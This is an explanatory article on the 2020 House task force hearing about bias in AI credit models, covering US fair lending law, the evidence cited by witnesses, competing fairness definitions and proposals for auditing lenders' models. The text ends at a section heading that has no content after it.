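# "Equitable Algorithms": the February 2020 House hearing on AI bias in financial services

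## Fair lending law and automated credit before the hearing

"Equitable Algorithms: Examining Ways to Reduce AI Bias in Financial Services" was a hearing of the US House of Representatives on discrimination by automated credit models. The House Committee on Financial Services' Task Force on Artificial Intelligence held it in Washington on 12 February 2020. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, chaired the task force, and Barry Loudermilk of Georgia was its ranking member, the senior Republican. Three of the five witnesses were computer scientists: Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania and Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Makada Henry-Nickie, who studied consumer finance at the Brookings Institution, and Bari Williams, an attorney who advised start-ups.

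In his opening statement, Foster said that hardly a week went by without a story about a biased lending algorithm (official transcript, House Committee on Financial Services, *Equitable Algorithms*, 2021). He mentioned credit cards that treated women worse, referring to the Apple Card, and loans whose terms depended on the borrower's school. Those loans were from Upstart, an online lender that a consumer group had criticised a week before the hearing. The committee's Democratic staff warned in their briefing memorandum (House Committee on Financial Services, *Equitable Algorithms*, 2020) that regulators would struggle to apply lending laws written without AI in mind.

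A lender builds a credit model from its records of past loans, which pair what it knew about each borrower (income, debts, payment history) with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A machine-learning algorithm uses these records to find the formula that best predicts the outcome from the borrower's details, usually by repeatedly adjusting numerical weights until the predicted default probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender applies the formula to new applicants and refuses those whose predicted risk is above a cutoff, or charges them more. Some lenders add alternative data, such as rent payments, from outside traditional credit files. The records contain outcomes only for loans the lender granted, so nobody knows how many of the people it refused would have repaid. The data used to build the model therefore include relatively few people from groups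 that lenders used to turn away.

### What the three statutes require

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) applies to every kind of credit, from mortgages to store cards. It first banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress widened it in 1976. Its central section, *Scope of prohibition* in the U.S. Code, now bans discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Under the same section, creditors must give every applicant a decision within thirty days. Applicants who are refused have a right to the specific reasons, even if the lender's model is too complicated to explain.

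The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers fewer kinds of loans than ECOA but adds handicap and familial status (chiefly, having children at home) as protected classes. Like ECOA, it also protects race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Its lending provision, the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), covers only loans for buying, building, improving, repairing or maintaining a home, and loans secured by one. A mortgage lender must therefore comply with both Acts, while the issuer of a credit card or an ordinary personal loan usually has only ECOA to consider.

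The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the data behind a decision, so it has no list of protected classes. Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep their files accurate, relevant and confidential. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, a lender that acts against a consumer even partly because of a credit report must notify the consumer and disclose the credit score it used.

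ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating by age, but the Fair Housing Act does not list age as a protected characteristic. Williams (2020), in *Proposed Testimony of use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, imagined a mortgage model that finds higher default rates among older people, and a lender that then cuts back its lending to them. She wrongly treated this as a case for the Fair Housing Act, and repeated the point when she testified. The lender would have violated ECOA. ECOA does let a scoring system consider age if the system is empirically derived and statistically sound, but the system may never count an elderly applicant's age against them. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, defines "elderly" as 62 or older. A sound model may therefore lower a 25-year-old's score because of age but not a 70-year-old's, however well age predicts default.

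### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of a protected trait, openly or through a stand-in for it. A lender commits it by subtracting points from women's scores, or by refusing certain ZIP codes to keep out Black borrowers. Disparate impact, which credit lawyers also call the "effects test", means disproportionate harm to a protected class from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. Most worries about machine learning concern disparate impact, because a developer can delete race from the data, intend no harm, and still produce a model that refuses far more Black applicants than white ones.

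A disparate impact case proceeds in three steps, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out for housing in a 2013 rule. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disproportionate harm. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another policy or model that serves the lender's interest with a smaller disparity.

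Suppose a bank has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants and could use either of two models. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 | 590 |
| Black applicants approved | 450 | 520 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Loans made | 1,050 | 1,110 |
| Defaults | 42 | 50 |

The adverse impact ratio is the approval rate of the protected class divided by that of the comparison group. For Model A, it is 45 percent divided by 60 percent, or 0.75. Auditors use this measure more than any other in regulating lending, according to *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025). People often judge the ratio against a benchmark of four-fifths, which Model A fails and Model B, at 0.88, passes. The benchmark comes from employment law, where federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring tests. Neither ECOA nor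 the Fair Housing Act contains it, and passing or failing it does not determine whether a lender has violated the law.

If the bank uses Model A, rejected Black applicants would first point to the gap in approvals, which is far too large to be chance with 1,000 people in each group. They would also have to show that the model caused the gap. The bank would answer that Model A predicts default and that avoiding default is a legitimate interest. The applicants would then present Model B.

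Model B produces eight additional defaults, but also 52 additional loans that borrowers repay. If the bank loses $5,000 on a default and earns $500 on a repaid loan, it loses $14,000 by switching to Model B. If it earns $1,000 on a repaid loan, it gains $12,000. So a higher default count does not by itself show that an alternative serves the lender worse. It was unclear in 2020 how much worse an alternative could perform and still count. Neither the official commentary to Regulation B nor HUD's 2013 rule gave a number. The commentary's test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means, and HUD's was whether another practice could serve the interest.

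### The legal position in February 2020

In 2015, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that plaintiffs may bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, concerned where Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing. Under Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, a statistical disparity is not enough on its own, and the plaintiff must show a "robust" causal link between the disparity and the defendant's policy.

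The 2015 decision that secured disparate impact claims in housing weakened them for other kinds of credit. Kennedy relied heavily on wording in the Fair Housing Act that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling, which refers to results rather than motives, and he compared it with similar phrases in employment statutes. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, which a court could read as covering only intentional discrimination. In a footnote to the memorandum, the staff of the House Committee on Financial Services acknowledged that the Court's reasoning had started a debate over whether ECOA covers disparate impact at all. Defenders of disparate impact under ECOA could reasonably reply that a Senate report on the 1976 amendments endorsed it and that Regulation B had long recognised it, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on the point.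 The doubt made little practical difference for mortgages, because the Fair Housing Act applied anyway, but it mattered a great deal for credit cards and personal loans, where ECOA was usually the only federal protection of this kind.

HUD, meanwhile, wanted to change the housing rule. Its proposal of August 2019, which it presented as bringing the 2013 rule into line with *Inclusive Communities*, would have made every plaintiff establish five elements at the outset, among them that the challenged policy was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary". It also offered three defences to a defendant who relied on a model:

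- The defendant could break the model down into its inputs and show that none of the important ones was a close substitute for a protected trait, and that the model predicted risk.
- It could show that a recognised third party had produced the model and set industry standards, and that the defendant was using it as intended.
- It could show that a neutral expert had validated the model and found no such substitutes among its inputs.

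The first defence looks very generous when applied to the invented bank. Each variable in Model A might be harmless on its own, while the variables together reproduce much of the racial gap. The bank could then defeat the claim before anyone compared Model A with Model B, since none of the three defences depends on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The second defence would have let a lender that bought a standard score assign responsibility to the vendor. HUD denied that it was creating a special exemption for algorithms and described the defences as guidance for complicated cases.

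The committee's Democratic staff thought the proposal would make algorithmic bias extremely hard to challenge. Henry-Nickie (2020), in *Testimony of Makada Henry-Nickie*, urged the task force to watch it closely and objected that the five new criteria would give a safe harbour to institutions that use algorithms to exploit consumers. Her worry was reasonable, but the protection for algorithms came from the three defences, not the five criteria, which would have burdened plaintiffs in every kind of case. The proposal was still pending when the task force met, and both HUD and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, have since revisited their rules.

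### The Berkeley mortgage study

The best-known evidence on whether algorithms discriminated less than loan officers came from *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the Era of FinTech* (2018), by Bartlett, Morse and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper addressed a persistent problem in earlier research. If Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages, a lender could always reply that they were riskier in some way the researcher had not observed.

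The researchers avoided this problem by studying mortgages on which the lender bears no credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee most conventional American mortgages, charge lenders a fee to take on the default risk. A fixed grid sets the fee according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. So if two borrowers fall in the same cell of the grid and one pays a higher interest rate, credit risk cannot justify the difference. The researchers treated credit risk as the only business justification that courts accept, and counted any remaining gap between ethnic groups as discrimination.

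Federal mortgage disclosure records gave ethnicity and income for about 54.8 million accepted and 53.6 million rejected applications between 2008 and 2015, but not interest rates or credit scores. The team therefore used machine learning to match the accepted loans with three commercial datasets that supplied the contract terms, repayment histories and other debts.

On loans for buying a home, Latino and Black borrowers paid 16.9 basis points more in interest than others (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Accounting for the grid and the timing of the loans reduced the gap to 8.6 basis points, and comparing borrowers within the same county and lender reduced it to 5.6. For "FinTech" lenders, which relied mainly on algorithmic scoring, the gap was 5.3 basis points, or about $93 in the first year of a $175,000 mortgage. On refinancing loans, the gap was 1 to 3 basis points.

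The results on rejections differed from those on pricing. Face-to-face lenders turned down Latino and Black applicants 4 percent more often, while FinTech lenders showed no such discrimination. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on pricing because the commercial datasets did not cover rejected applications, so the researchers had to use neighbourhood figures in place of rejected applicants' own credit scores and loan-to-value ratios.

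Two versions of the study were cited at the hearing. Williams cited a gap of 6 to 9 basis points and a cost to minority borrowers of $250–500 million a year, both from the October 2018 draft. The 6 to 9 basis points apply only to purchase loans. The cost estimate is based on an average gap across purchase and refinance loans, which were assumed to make up 20 and 80 percent of the market. That average is roughly 2 to 4 basis points, applied to about $1.2 trillion of minority borrowers' mortgage debt.

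Henry-Nickie cited a 2019 draft for the figures of 5.3 basis points and $765 million a year. The abstract of the 2019 working paper gives $765 million as the cost of discrimination by all lenders, with gaps of 7.9 basis points on purchases and 3.6 on refinancing. The 5.3 is the estimate for FinTech lenders alone. By putting the two figures together in a passage about algorithmic lending, she made the $765 million sound like the harm done by algorithms, although it also included discrimination by lenders who decided face to face.

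The final version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), appeared two years after the hearing. It put the cost at over $450 million a year, now also counting loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). This is the figure to use, and it is well below the one Henry-Nickie gave Congress. FinTech lenders' disparities were similar to those of other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but lower on FHA loans made in 2009–2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018–2019.

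Williams also told the task force that the study had found denial rates of 19 percent for Black borrowers and almost 14 percent for Latino borrowers. Her written statement correctly attributes these figures to federal data on conventional loans in 2017. Her spoken error led Loudermilk to take the figures for an AI system's decisions and ask how anyone knew those decisions were wrong. The figures covered the whole conventional market, and the Berkeley draft's findings on rejections had favoured the algorithms.

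Henry-Nickie suggested that a lender's algorithm might charge more for equal risk because its training data underrepresents minorities or reflects past discrimination. The researchers' own explanation was that lenders can charge more where competition is weak, or where they can identify borrowers who are unlikely to shop around. This fits the study's design better, because the grid removes default prediction from the comparison. For the same reason, a more accurate default model would not close the gap.

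A month before the hearing, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) disputed that there was a gap in price at all. Their Federal Reserve paper, *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, examined interest rates together with fees and discount points (sums borrowers pay up front to lower their rate). They also found that minority borrowers paid higher rates, but that differences in discount points offset the gap and that lenders offered everyone the same menu of rates and points. On this account, minority borrowers chose, or could only afford, the options with higher rates and lower upfront payments. Bartlett and colleagues had checked their 2018 results against the use of points and kept to their conclusion in 2022, so the disagreement remains. The evidence for a gap in interest rates is much stronger than the evidence that the gap reflects discrimination.

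### The Apple Card complaint

The Apple Card case, which had put credit algorithms in the news, had far less data behind it. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the card, which Goldman Sachs issued, had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. He said Apple's staff could only blame the algorithm. Other couples told similar stories, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

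That investigation was still under way when the task force met, but Henry-Nickie treated the matter as settled in her written statement, writing that the developer had "revealed" the card to be biased by gender. Foster was more careful, remarking during the questions that a lender who looks at one spouse's credit information may set a different limit from one who looks at both, and that there was no obvious right answer to how widely a lender should look.

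In March 2021, the department reported that it had examined the underwriting data of nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or by disparate impact. Women and men with similar credit profiles had received similar terms. Many complainants had assumed that spouses who share their finances must have the same credit standing, but a person who only uses a partner's account can have much less credit history than the partner who holds it. The department did fault Goldman Sachs and Apple for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had left applicants unable to find out why they got the limits they did.

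## What the witnesses said about bias and fairness in credit models

### How a model trained for accuracy comes to discriminate

A credit model can treat groups unequally even if nobody who built it was prejudiced or careless. *Testimony of Prof. Michael Kearns* (2020) traces the problem to the basic method of machine learning, which looks for the model with the smallest total error. That model may have a much higher false rejection rate (the share of applicants who would have repaid but are refused) for Black applicants than for white ones. Standard training will select it anyway, because its only objective is accuracy.

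Small groups suffer most because their errors add little to the total. Suppose a lender's records cover 9,000 white and 1,000 Black borrowers (the numbers are invented). A change to the model lowers the error rate for white borrowers by one percentage point, which removes 90 errors, and raises it for Black borrowers by five points, which adds 50. Total errors fall by 40, so the training algorithm makes the change.

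Past discrimination also affects the records. Williams mentioned the lower pay of women and Black workers, and redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods. Ghani warned in his written statement that an algorithm told to reproduce past human decisions will do so, whatever the race or income of the people concerned. His warning applies most directly to a model that predicts whom loan officers approved. A model that predicts repayment does not copy those decisions, but it still depends on incomes and credit histories that discrimination has shaped. Henry-Nickie added that a model can become biased later, when the data it receives change.

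Kearns also told the task force that bias routinely appears even when the training data are unbiased. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, demonstrates this with a made-up example in which an employer predicts job applicants' aptitude from a résumé score. The two groups of applicants are equally large, the data are accurate, and the formula does not use group membership. Average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B.

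A résumé score is a noisy measure of aptitude, so an extreme score is partly luck. The best-fitting formula therefore multiplies every score by two-thirds, which pulls predictions towards the overall average of zero. Group A's average prediction is 0.67 when its true average is 1, and group B's is −0.67 when its true average is −1. The formula underrates A and overrates B, leaving a gap of 0.67 between their average errors that more data would not close.

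By another measure, the same formula is biased against B. If the employer hires everyone with a predicted aptitude above zero, and applicants count as capable when their true aptitude is above zero, the paper's assumptions imply that the employer rejects about 16 percent of capable applicants in A and 32 percent in B. More of B's capable applicants have a true aptitude only just above zero, so a slightly unlucky résumé score is enough to exclude them.

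### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

To calculate a false rejection rate, a lender must know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The bank therefore knows of 3,831 good borrowers, but it doesn't know how many of the 5,780 people it refused would have repaid. Its false rejection rate was 23 percent if 20 percent of them would have repaid, and 55 percent if 80 percent would have. Statisticians use methods called reject inference to guess the missing outcomes, but the paper argues that the bank's data cannot determine what those methods are supposed to correct.

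Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in false rejection rates between groups is always zero when measured only among approved applicants, since none of them were rejected. A lender can instead predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but the measured gap then depends partly on how many people in each group it rejected and how wrong its predictions about them are. An algorithm trained to shrink the measured gap may only exploit those errors, leaving the true gap as large as before.

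This is a serious weakness in Kearns's proposal, because equal false rejection rates were his main example of a fairness requirement. Approval rates are much easier to check. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that an auditor can compare them using only the model's decisions and the applicants' demographic data.

Kearns said lenders could get the missing data through what computer scientists call exploration, which means granting some loans at random, without regard to the applicant's characteristics. He said lenders rarely do this, but some have. A Nigerian digital lender studied in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) automatically approved 4 percent of its new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020, whatever their credit scores. Kreditech, a German lender of small loans, granted credit to a sample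 of customers without scoring them, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). The Nigerian offers started at between about $3 and $36, so each default cost little, whereas granting mortgages at random could lead to much larger losses.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

In *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2020) said that researchers had proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. He used the example of predicting university grades. One definition requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women. Another requires the average error to be the same, so that the system does not overrate one sex and underrate the other.

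A group's average error is its average prediction minus its average outcome. Subtracting one group's figures from the other's gives:

gap in errors = gap in predictions − gap in outcomes

If two groups have the same average prediction, the gap between their average errors is as large as the gap between their average outcomes. Both definitions of fairness can hold only if the groups have the same average outcome. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to a human admissions officer as well as a machine.

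Loan approvals raise a similar problem. In a hypothetical example, a lender can predict repayment perfectly, and 800 of 1,000 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 500 of 1,000 in another.

| Policy | Approved, first / second group | Good borrowers refused | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone who would repay | 800 / 500 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Approve 650 in each group | 650 / 650 | 150 / 0 | 0 / 150 |
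| Approve 650 in each group, with equal false rejection rates | 650 / 650 | 150 / 94 | 0 / 244 |

The first policy makes no mistakes, but its adverse impact ratio is 0.63, well below the four-fifths benchmark. Under equal approvals, the lender must refuse at least 150 good borrowers in the first group, or 19 percent of them. The lender can then equalise false rejection rates too, but only by refusing 94 good borrowers in the second group and lending to 94 more people who will default. This satisfies both definitions, but through decisions that nobody would choose for their own sake. Ghani made the general point at the hearing that random decisions can be somewhat fair but do not get loans to the people who should have them.

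Even definitions of fairness that sound alike can conflict. Ghani's written statement listed five definitions of a fair loan decision, which cannot all be met at once. One requires that equal numbers of people in each group be wrongly refused, while another requires that equal shares of each group's deserving applicants be refused. In the invented example, a lender that refuses 10 percent of the deserving applicants in each group refuses 80 people in the first and 50 in the second. A third definition compares the share of refused applicants in each group who deserved a loan. If the lender also refuses everyone who would default, that share is 29 percent in the first group and 9 percent in the second.

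Henry-Nickie warned that equalising outcomes can hurt the people it is supposed to help. She said that in one study, equalising results between two groups had harmed qualified members of a protected class. She did not name the study, so readers cannot check the claim from the record, but the third policy in the table shows how it could happen. Under that policy, the second group gets 150 more loans than under the first, but 94 of its good borrowers lose theirs.

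Williams gave the task force two definitions of fairness within a minute. She first described it as an equal chance of a favourable outcome for all groups. Trey Hollingsworth, an Indiana Republican, asked whether she meant regardless of people's circumstances or only for individuals in similar situations, and she said the latter. In the invented example, the first definition would require equal approval rates, while the second would allow 800 approvals in one group and 500 in the other, as long as the lender treated people with the same finances alike.

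Kearns added that more fairness by race may require less fairness by gender, and that all the definitions under discussion protected only groups. Equal false rejection rates don't help a Black applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses; they only mean that the lender wrongly refuses white applicants at the same rate. Thomas thought that regulators and social scientists should choose the definition, with computer scientists advising on which ones are compatible and what trade-offs they involve. He thought this would also protect companies, since a lender that satisfies one reasonable definition can still be accused of racism for violating another.

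These conflicts also bear on Loudermilk's question about how anyone knew the mortgage denial rates Williams cited were wrong. A difference in approval rates does not mean that a model predicts badly, as the first policy in the table shows. Henry-Nickie replied that context matters and that the worrying case would be a model that denied minority borrowers because of their race. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would want to compare repayment among similar applicants from each group, including those the lender refused, but the repayment data for refused applicants are missing. Accurate predictions would not settle the legal question either, because a less discriminatory alternative might exist.

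### Thomas's grade experiment and the Seldonian algorithm

Thomas offered the task force a method for enforcing a definition of fairness once someone has chosen one. He and his colleagues had tested the method on loan data, but he described a simpler experiment on students' grades, arguing that the fairness issues were the same.

The data covered 43,303 students in Brazil. The researchers used scores on nine entrance exams to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. They tried three standard methods: linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On average, all three predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the average errors for the two groups differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points. None of the models used gender as an input.

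The researchers called their alternative a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Thomas and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. The user defines the unwanted behaviour and sets a tolerance and a confidence level. Here the gap between the average errors for men and women had to be at most 0.05 points, with 95 percent confidence.
2. The algorithm sets aside 80 percent of the data. With the other 20 percent, it searches for a candidate model that predicts grades well and seems likely to pass the later test.
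3. It runs a safety test on the data it set aside. It measures the candidate's gap there and adds a margin for sampling error, which is smaller when there are more data.
4. If the gap plus the margin is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The test needs separate data because the search might find a model that looks fair only on the records used to choose it. In the paper, the guarantee is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the training data, a(D) is the model the algorithm returns, g is the measured unfairness minus the tolerance, and δ is the permitted chance of failure, here 5 percent. If researchers drew many sets of training data and ran the algorithm on each, no more than about 5 percent of the runs should return a model whose unfairness exceeds the tolerance.

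The gap fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 points in the three versions tested, and the Seldonian algorithm always found a solution. Prediction error rose slightly. A simpler method, which adds a penalty for unfairness during training, reduced the gap to 0.04 points with a heavy penalty but left it at 0.26 with a light one. The advantage of the Seldonian approach is that the user sets a tolerance in grade points instead of having to guess the right penalty.

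The guarantee covers only the harm that the user specified, so a model that passes a test for gender may still fail one for race. The versions used on the grades were "quasi-Seldonian", because their margin for error relied on a statistical approximation. In the résumé example, the strict version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while the approximate version needed about 10,000. The later method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) keeps the candidate search and the separate test, but is designed to reduce the failures that occur when repeated searching on the same data makes the algorithm overestimate its candidate's chance of passing.

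The safety test assumes that future applicants resemble the people in the data, which is its most important limit for lenders. A model trained on approved borrowers could pass the test and still be unfair to applicants like those the lender used to refuse. Thomas acknowledged that data may not represent the population and that a system that was fair last month may be unfair today. He suggested that regulators should require sound methods and quick repairs, because demanding certainty that a system is fair "may be asking the impossible".

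### Forbidding inputs or constraining outputs

Kearns thought that consumer finance law was wrong to try to prevent discrimination by restricting what goes into a model. He argued that deleting race achieves little because a model can use proxies such as ZIP code. He added that a ban on using race can harm the group it is meant to protect. For example, a short credit history might be a sign of risk among white applicants but not among Black applicants, if more Black applicants have borrowed from lenders that do not report to credit bureaus. A model without race would have to treat all short histories alike. If most of its training data came from white borrowers, it would refuse many Black applicants who would have repaid.

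His alternative was to add a fairness constraint on the results, such as similar false rejection rates across races, and otherwise "let the model use any inputs it wants". Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether any panelist disagreed that bias should not be defined by inputs. The House Financial Services Committee's transcript records no objection.

The law is stricter than the panel was. A lender that feeds race into its model, or sets a lower cutoff for one race to equalise false rejections, is using race to decide who gets credit. That can be disparate treatment, even if the lender means to help a disadvantaged group. But a lender can constrain a model's outputs without making race an input. Thomas's algorithm used students' gender to choose and test the model, while the finished model predicted grades from exam scores alone. A lender could defend this design more easily, although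 race would still have influenced its choice of model.

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test for discrimination. Lenders still typically begin by reviewing each variable for protected traits and close proxies, and some sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. They then test the models that pose the greatest fair lending risk for disparate impact. This combines the restrictions on inputs that Kearns criticised with the testing of outcomes that he recommended.

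Some evidence also suggests that removing race can help. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) tested models that predicted mortgage approvals. Leaving out race cut a neural network's unfairness score from 0.077 to 0.022 with no loss of accuracy, and reduced unfairness more than rebalancing the data did. The result does not refute Kearns, because the models were predicting lenders' past decisions. If those decisions depended on race, a model given the applicant's race can copy the discrimination directly. No model reached a score of zero, which fits his point about proxies.

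Constraining outputs by race also requires data on race, and Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask for it. Mortgages are the main exception, since federal rules require lenders to collect it for monitoring. For credit cards and personal loans, lenders and regulators often estimate race from names and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood and of people who share the applicant's surname. It might give someone a 70 percent probability of being Black, and errors in such estimates carry over into any measured disparity. Henry-Nickie told the task force that the CFPB's use of BISG in car lending had become extremely political and had ended up hurting consumers. Ghani recommended in his statement that regulators arrange to collect data on race, gender and income where they need it to measure equity.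 For most non-mortgage credit, that would mean changing Regulation B or widening its exceptions.

Ghani also argued that an algorithm with fair outputs can still lead to unfair results, because people may override its recommendations in a biased way or the resulting decisions may help one group more than another. He reported preliminary work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office suggesting that a biased algorithm could still contribute to equitable results if officials tailored their interventions to compensate. Kearns agreed that the whole process matters, but pointed out that many lending decisions are now fully automated, so there is no later stage at which a person could correct the model's output.

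### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Kearns wrote that making models fair would inevitably make them less accurate, because the developer adds a condition beyond accuracy. He proposed measuring the loss of accuracy by varying the permitted gap in false rejection rates and recording the best possible accuracy at each level. Society could then choose a point on the resulting curve. He told the task force that, for a lender, lower accuracy means more defaults or fewer loans to people who would have repaid.

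His reasoning proves a little less than he claimed. On the same data, the best model that satisfies a constraint cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, but it can be equally accurate. A lender also may not be using the best model available, in which case it could improve both fairness and accuracy.

Foster asked whether a lender under a fairness constraint would lose profitable customers to an unconstrained rival. Kearns did not know of research on that exact question, and Ghani replied that nobody could be sure profits would fall. Lenders had never given loans to certain kinds of people, he said, so they did not know how those people would have repaid, and some might turn out to be good customers. This is compatible with Kearns's argument, which concerns accuracy on a fixed set of data, because Ghani was talking about profits from people whom the data leave out.

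Later research supports a middle position. Laufer and colleagues emphasise that developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but approve different people, and that some of these models have smaller disparities. In tests on real datasets, they generated alternative models at random and sometimes reduced disparity on new data with no loss of performance. They also show mathematically that a population's size and outcomes limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. Finding the best combination can be computationally very hard, though they expect this to matter little in practice.

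The accuracy lost by reducing gaps in error rates between groups varies greatly between datasets. *findr* (2026) trained credit models with increasingly heavy penalties for unequal error rates, producing curves much like those Kearns had in mind. On one small dataset, the gap shrank with little visible loss of accuracy. On data about credit card defaults in Taiwan, the models could almost eliminate the gap, but their prediction error rose sharply. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Fuster and colleagues in which machine-learning credit models were more accurate on average than traditional ones but had larger racial gaps.

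Kearns was therefore right that some reductions in disparity lower accuracy, but wrong to call that loss inevitable. A lender has to search for alternative models to learn how much accuracy it would lose by reducing disparities, and Black and colleagues found that lenders' search methods vary widely. Ghani's suggestion about profits is harder to test, because a lender would have to lend to some applicants whom its current model rejects.

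## Proposals for audits and testing standards, and what became of them

A lender has to test its model to find out how fair the model is and what the lender would give up by using a fairer one. Members and witnesses at the hearing wanted lenders to test, but differed on who should check the results, when, and with how much access to the model.

Foster raised two possibilities in his opening statement. Expert third parties could audit algorithms, much as accountants audit a company's books, or lenders could regularly test their own models and send the results to regulators. He thought the second would suit models that keep changing. The comparison with accounting is imperfect because accountants check the books against Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, while no comparable standard specified which definition of fairness an auditor of credit models should apply, or how much accuracy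 a lender should give up to meet it.

Williams proposed testing products before they go on sale. Her "AI Bill of Rights", attached to her written statement, would keep a product off the market if its disparate impact on a marginalised group exceeded a threshold, which she left as "TBD%". Model B in the invented bank, with an adverse impact ratio of 0.88, would pass if the threshold were 0.80 and fail if it were 0.90. Her rule had no exception for business need, so it would have been stricter than disparate impact law.

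Ghani set out the most complete plan in his statement to the House Committee on Financial Services. He recommended that developers prove a system in a trial before using it and monitor it for as long as it runs. They would publish what they built it to do, how they tested it and which people it fails. Regulators would compare the system with the human decisions it replaces and decide when it should "expire" and need renewal. He wanted agencies such as the CFPB to do this work with more training and tools, and he opposed creating a single federal regulator for AI.

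He also wanted those agencies to judge outcomes, whereas Thomas suggested regulating the process, because a lender can ensure fairness only with high probability. If 1,000 lenders each used a method that is 95 percent reliable, about 50 of them could end up with unfair models without being careless. Regulators judging outcomes would hold all 50 responsible, while those judging the process would check only whether each lender had used a sound method and repaired the model quickly. Thomas did not say how a regulator could tell bad luck from misuse.

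Loudermilk wanted programmers to log everything that goes into a model during training, ranked by importance, so that investigators could trace a suspected bias. He conceded that this would not explain the more complex models. He also thought applicants might need a way to appeal to a person when a machine makes the final decision on a loan. ECOA entitles them to reasons for a refusal, but not to a second decision. Ghani told him that a company should disclose the whole audit trail, not just its code or data. That trail would include what the company wanted the system to achieve, how it turned that into technical requirements, and the evidence that the system met them and still does.

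Henry-Nickie looked to the rules that banks already followed for their models, mainly SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on validating and monitoring models. The guidance's standing was in doubt because the Government Accountability Office had concluded in October 2019 that it was subject to the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules. She asked the task force to encourage the CFPB to write a parallel framework focused on consumers.

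### When an auditor has to look inside

Kearns pointed out that a computer can check a model against most definitions of fairness. For example, an auditor can run a model on many applicants' records and compare false rejection rates by race. Foster asked whether such a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, would be enough for regulators, or whether they would have to see "the guts of the algorithm".

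Thomas said that whether a black-box test is enough depends on how fairness is defined. It is enough if the rule limits differences in approval or error rates. If the rule forbids using race, the auditor may have to look inside the model, since it can use other variables as a proxy for race. Kearns thought black-box tests could go a long way, although he said seeing the code is always better. He also warned against testing a model in isolation. Studies had found that Google sometimes showed advertisements for science and technology to fewer women because other advertisers outbid them for women's attention, not because of Google's prediction model.

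Neither man discussed the search for a less discriminatory alternative, which requires more access than either kind of test because the auditor must be able to train other models on the lender's data and compare them with the one in use. Upstart, the lender Foster had alluded to in his opening statement, eventually underwent both kinds of test and such a search.

### Upstart's no-action letter

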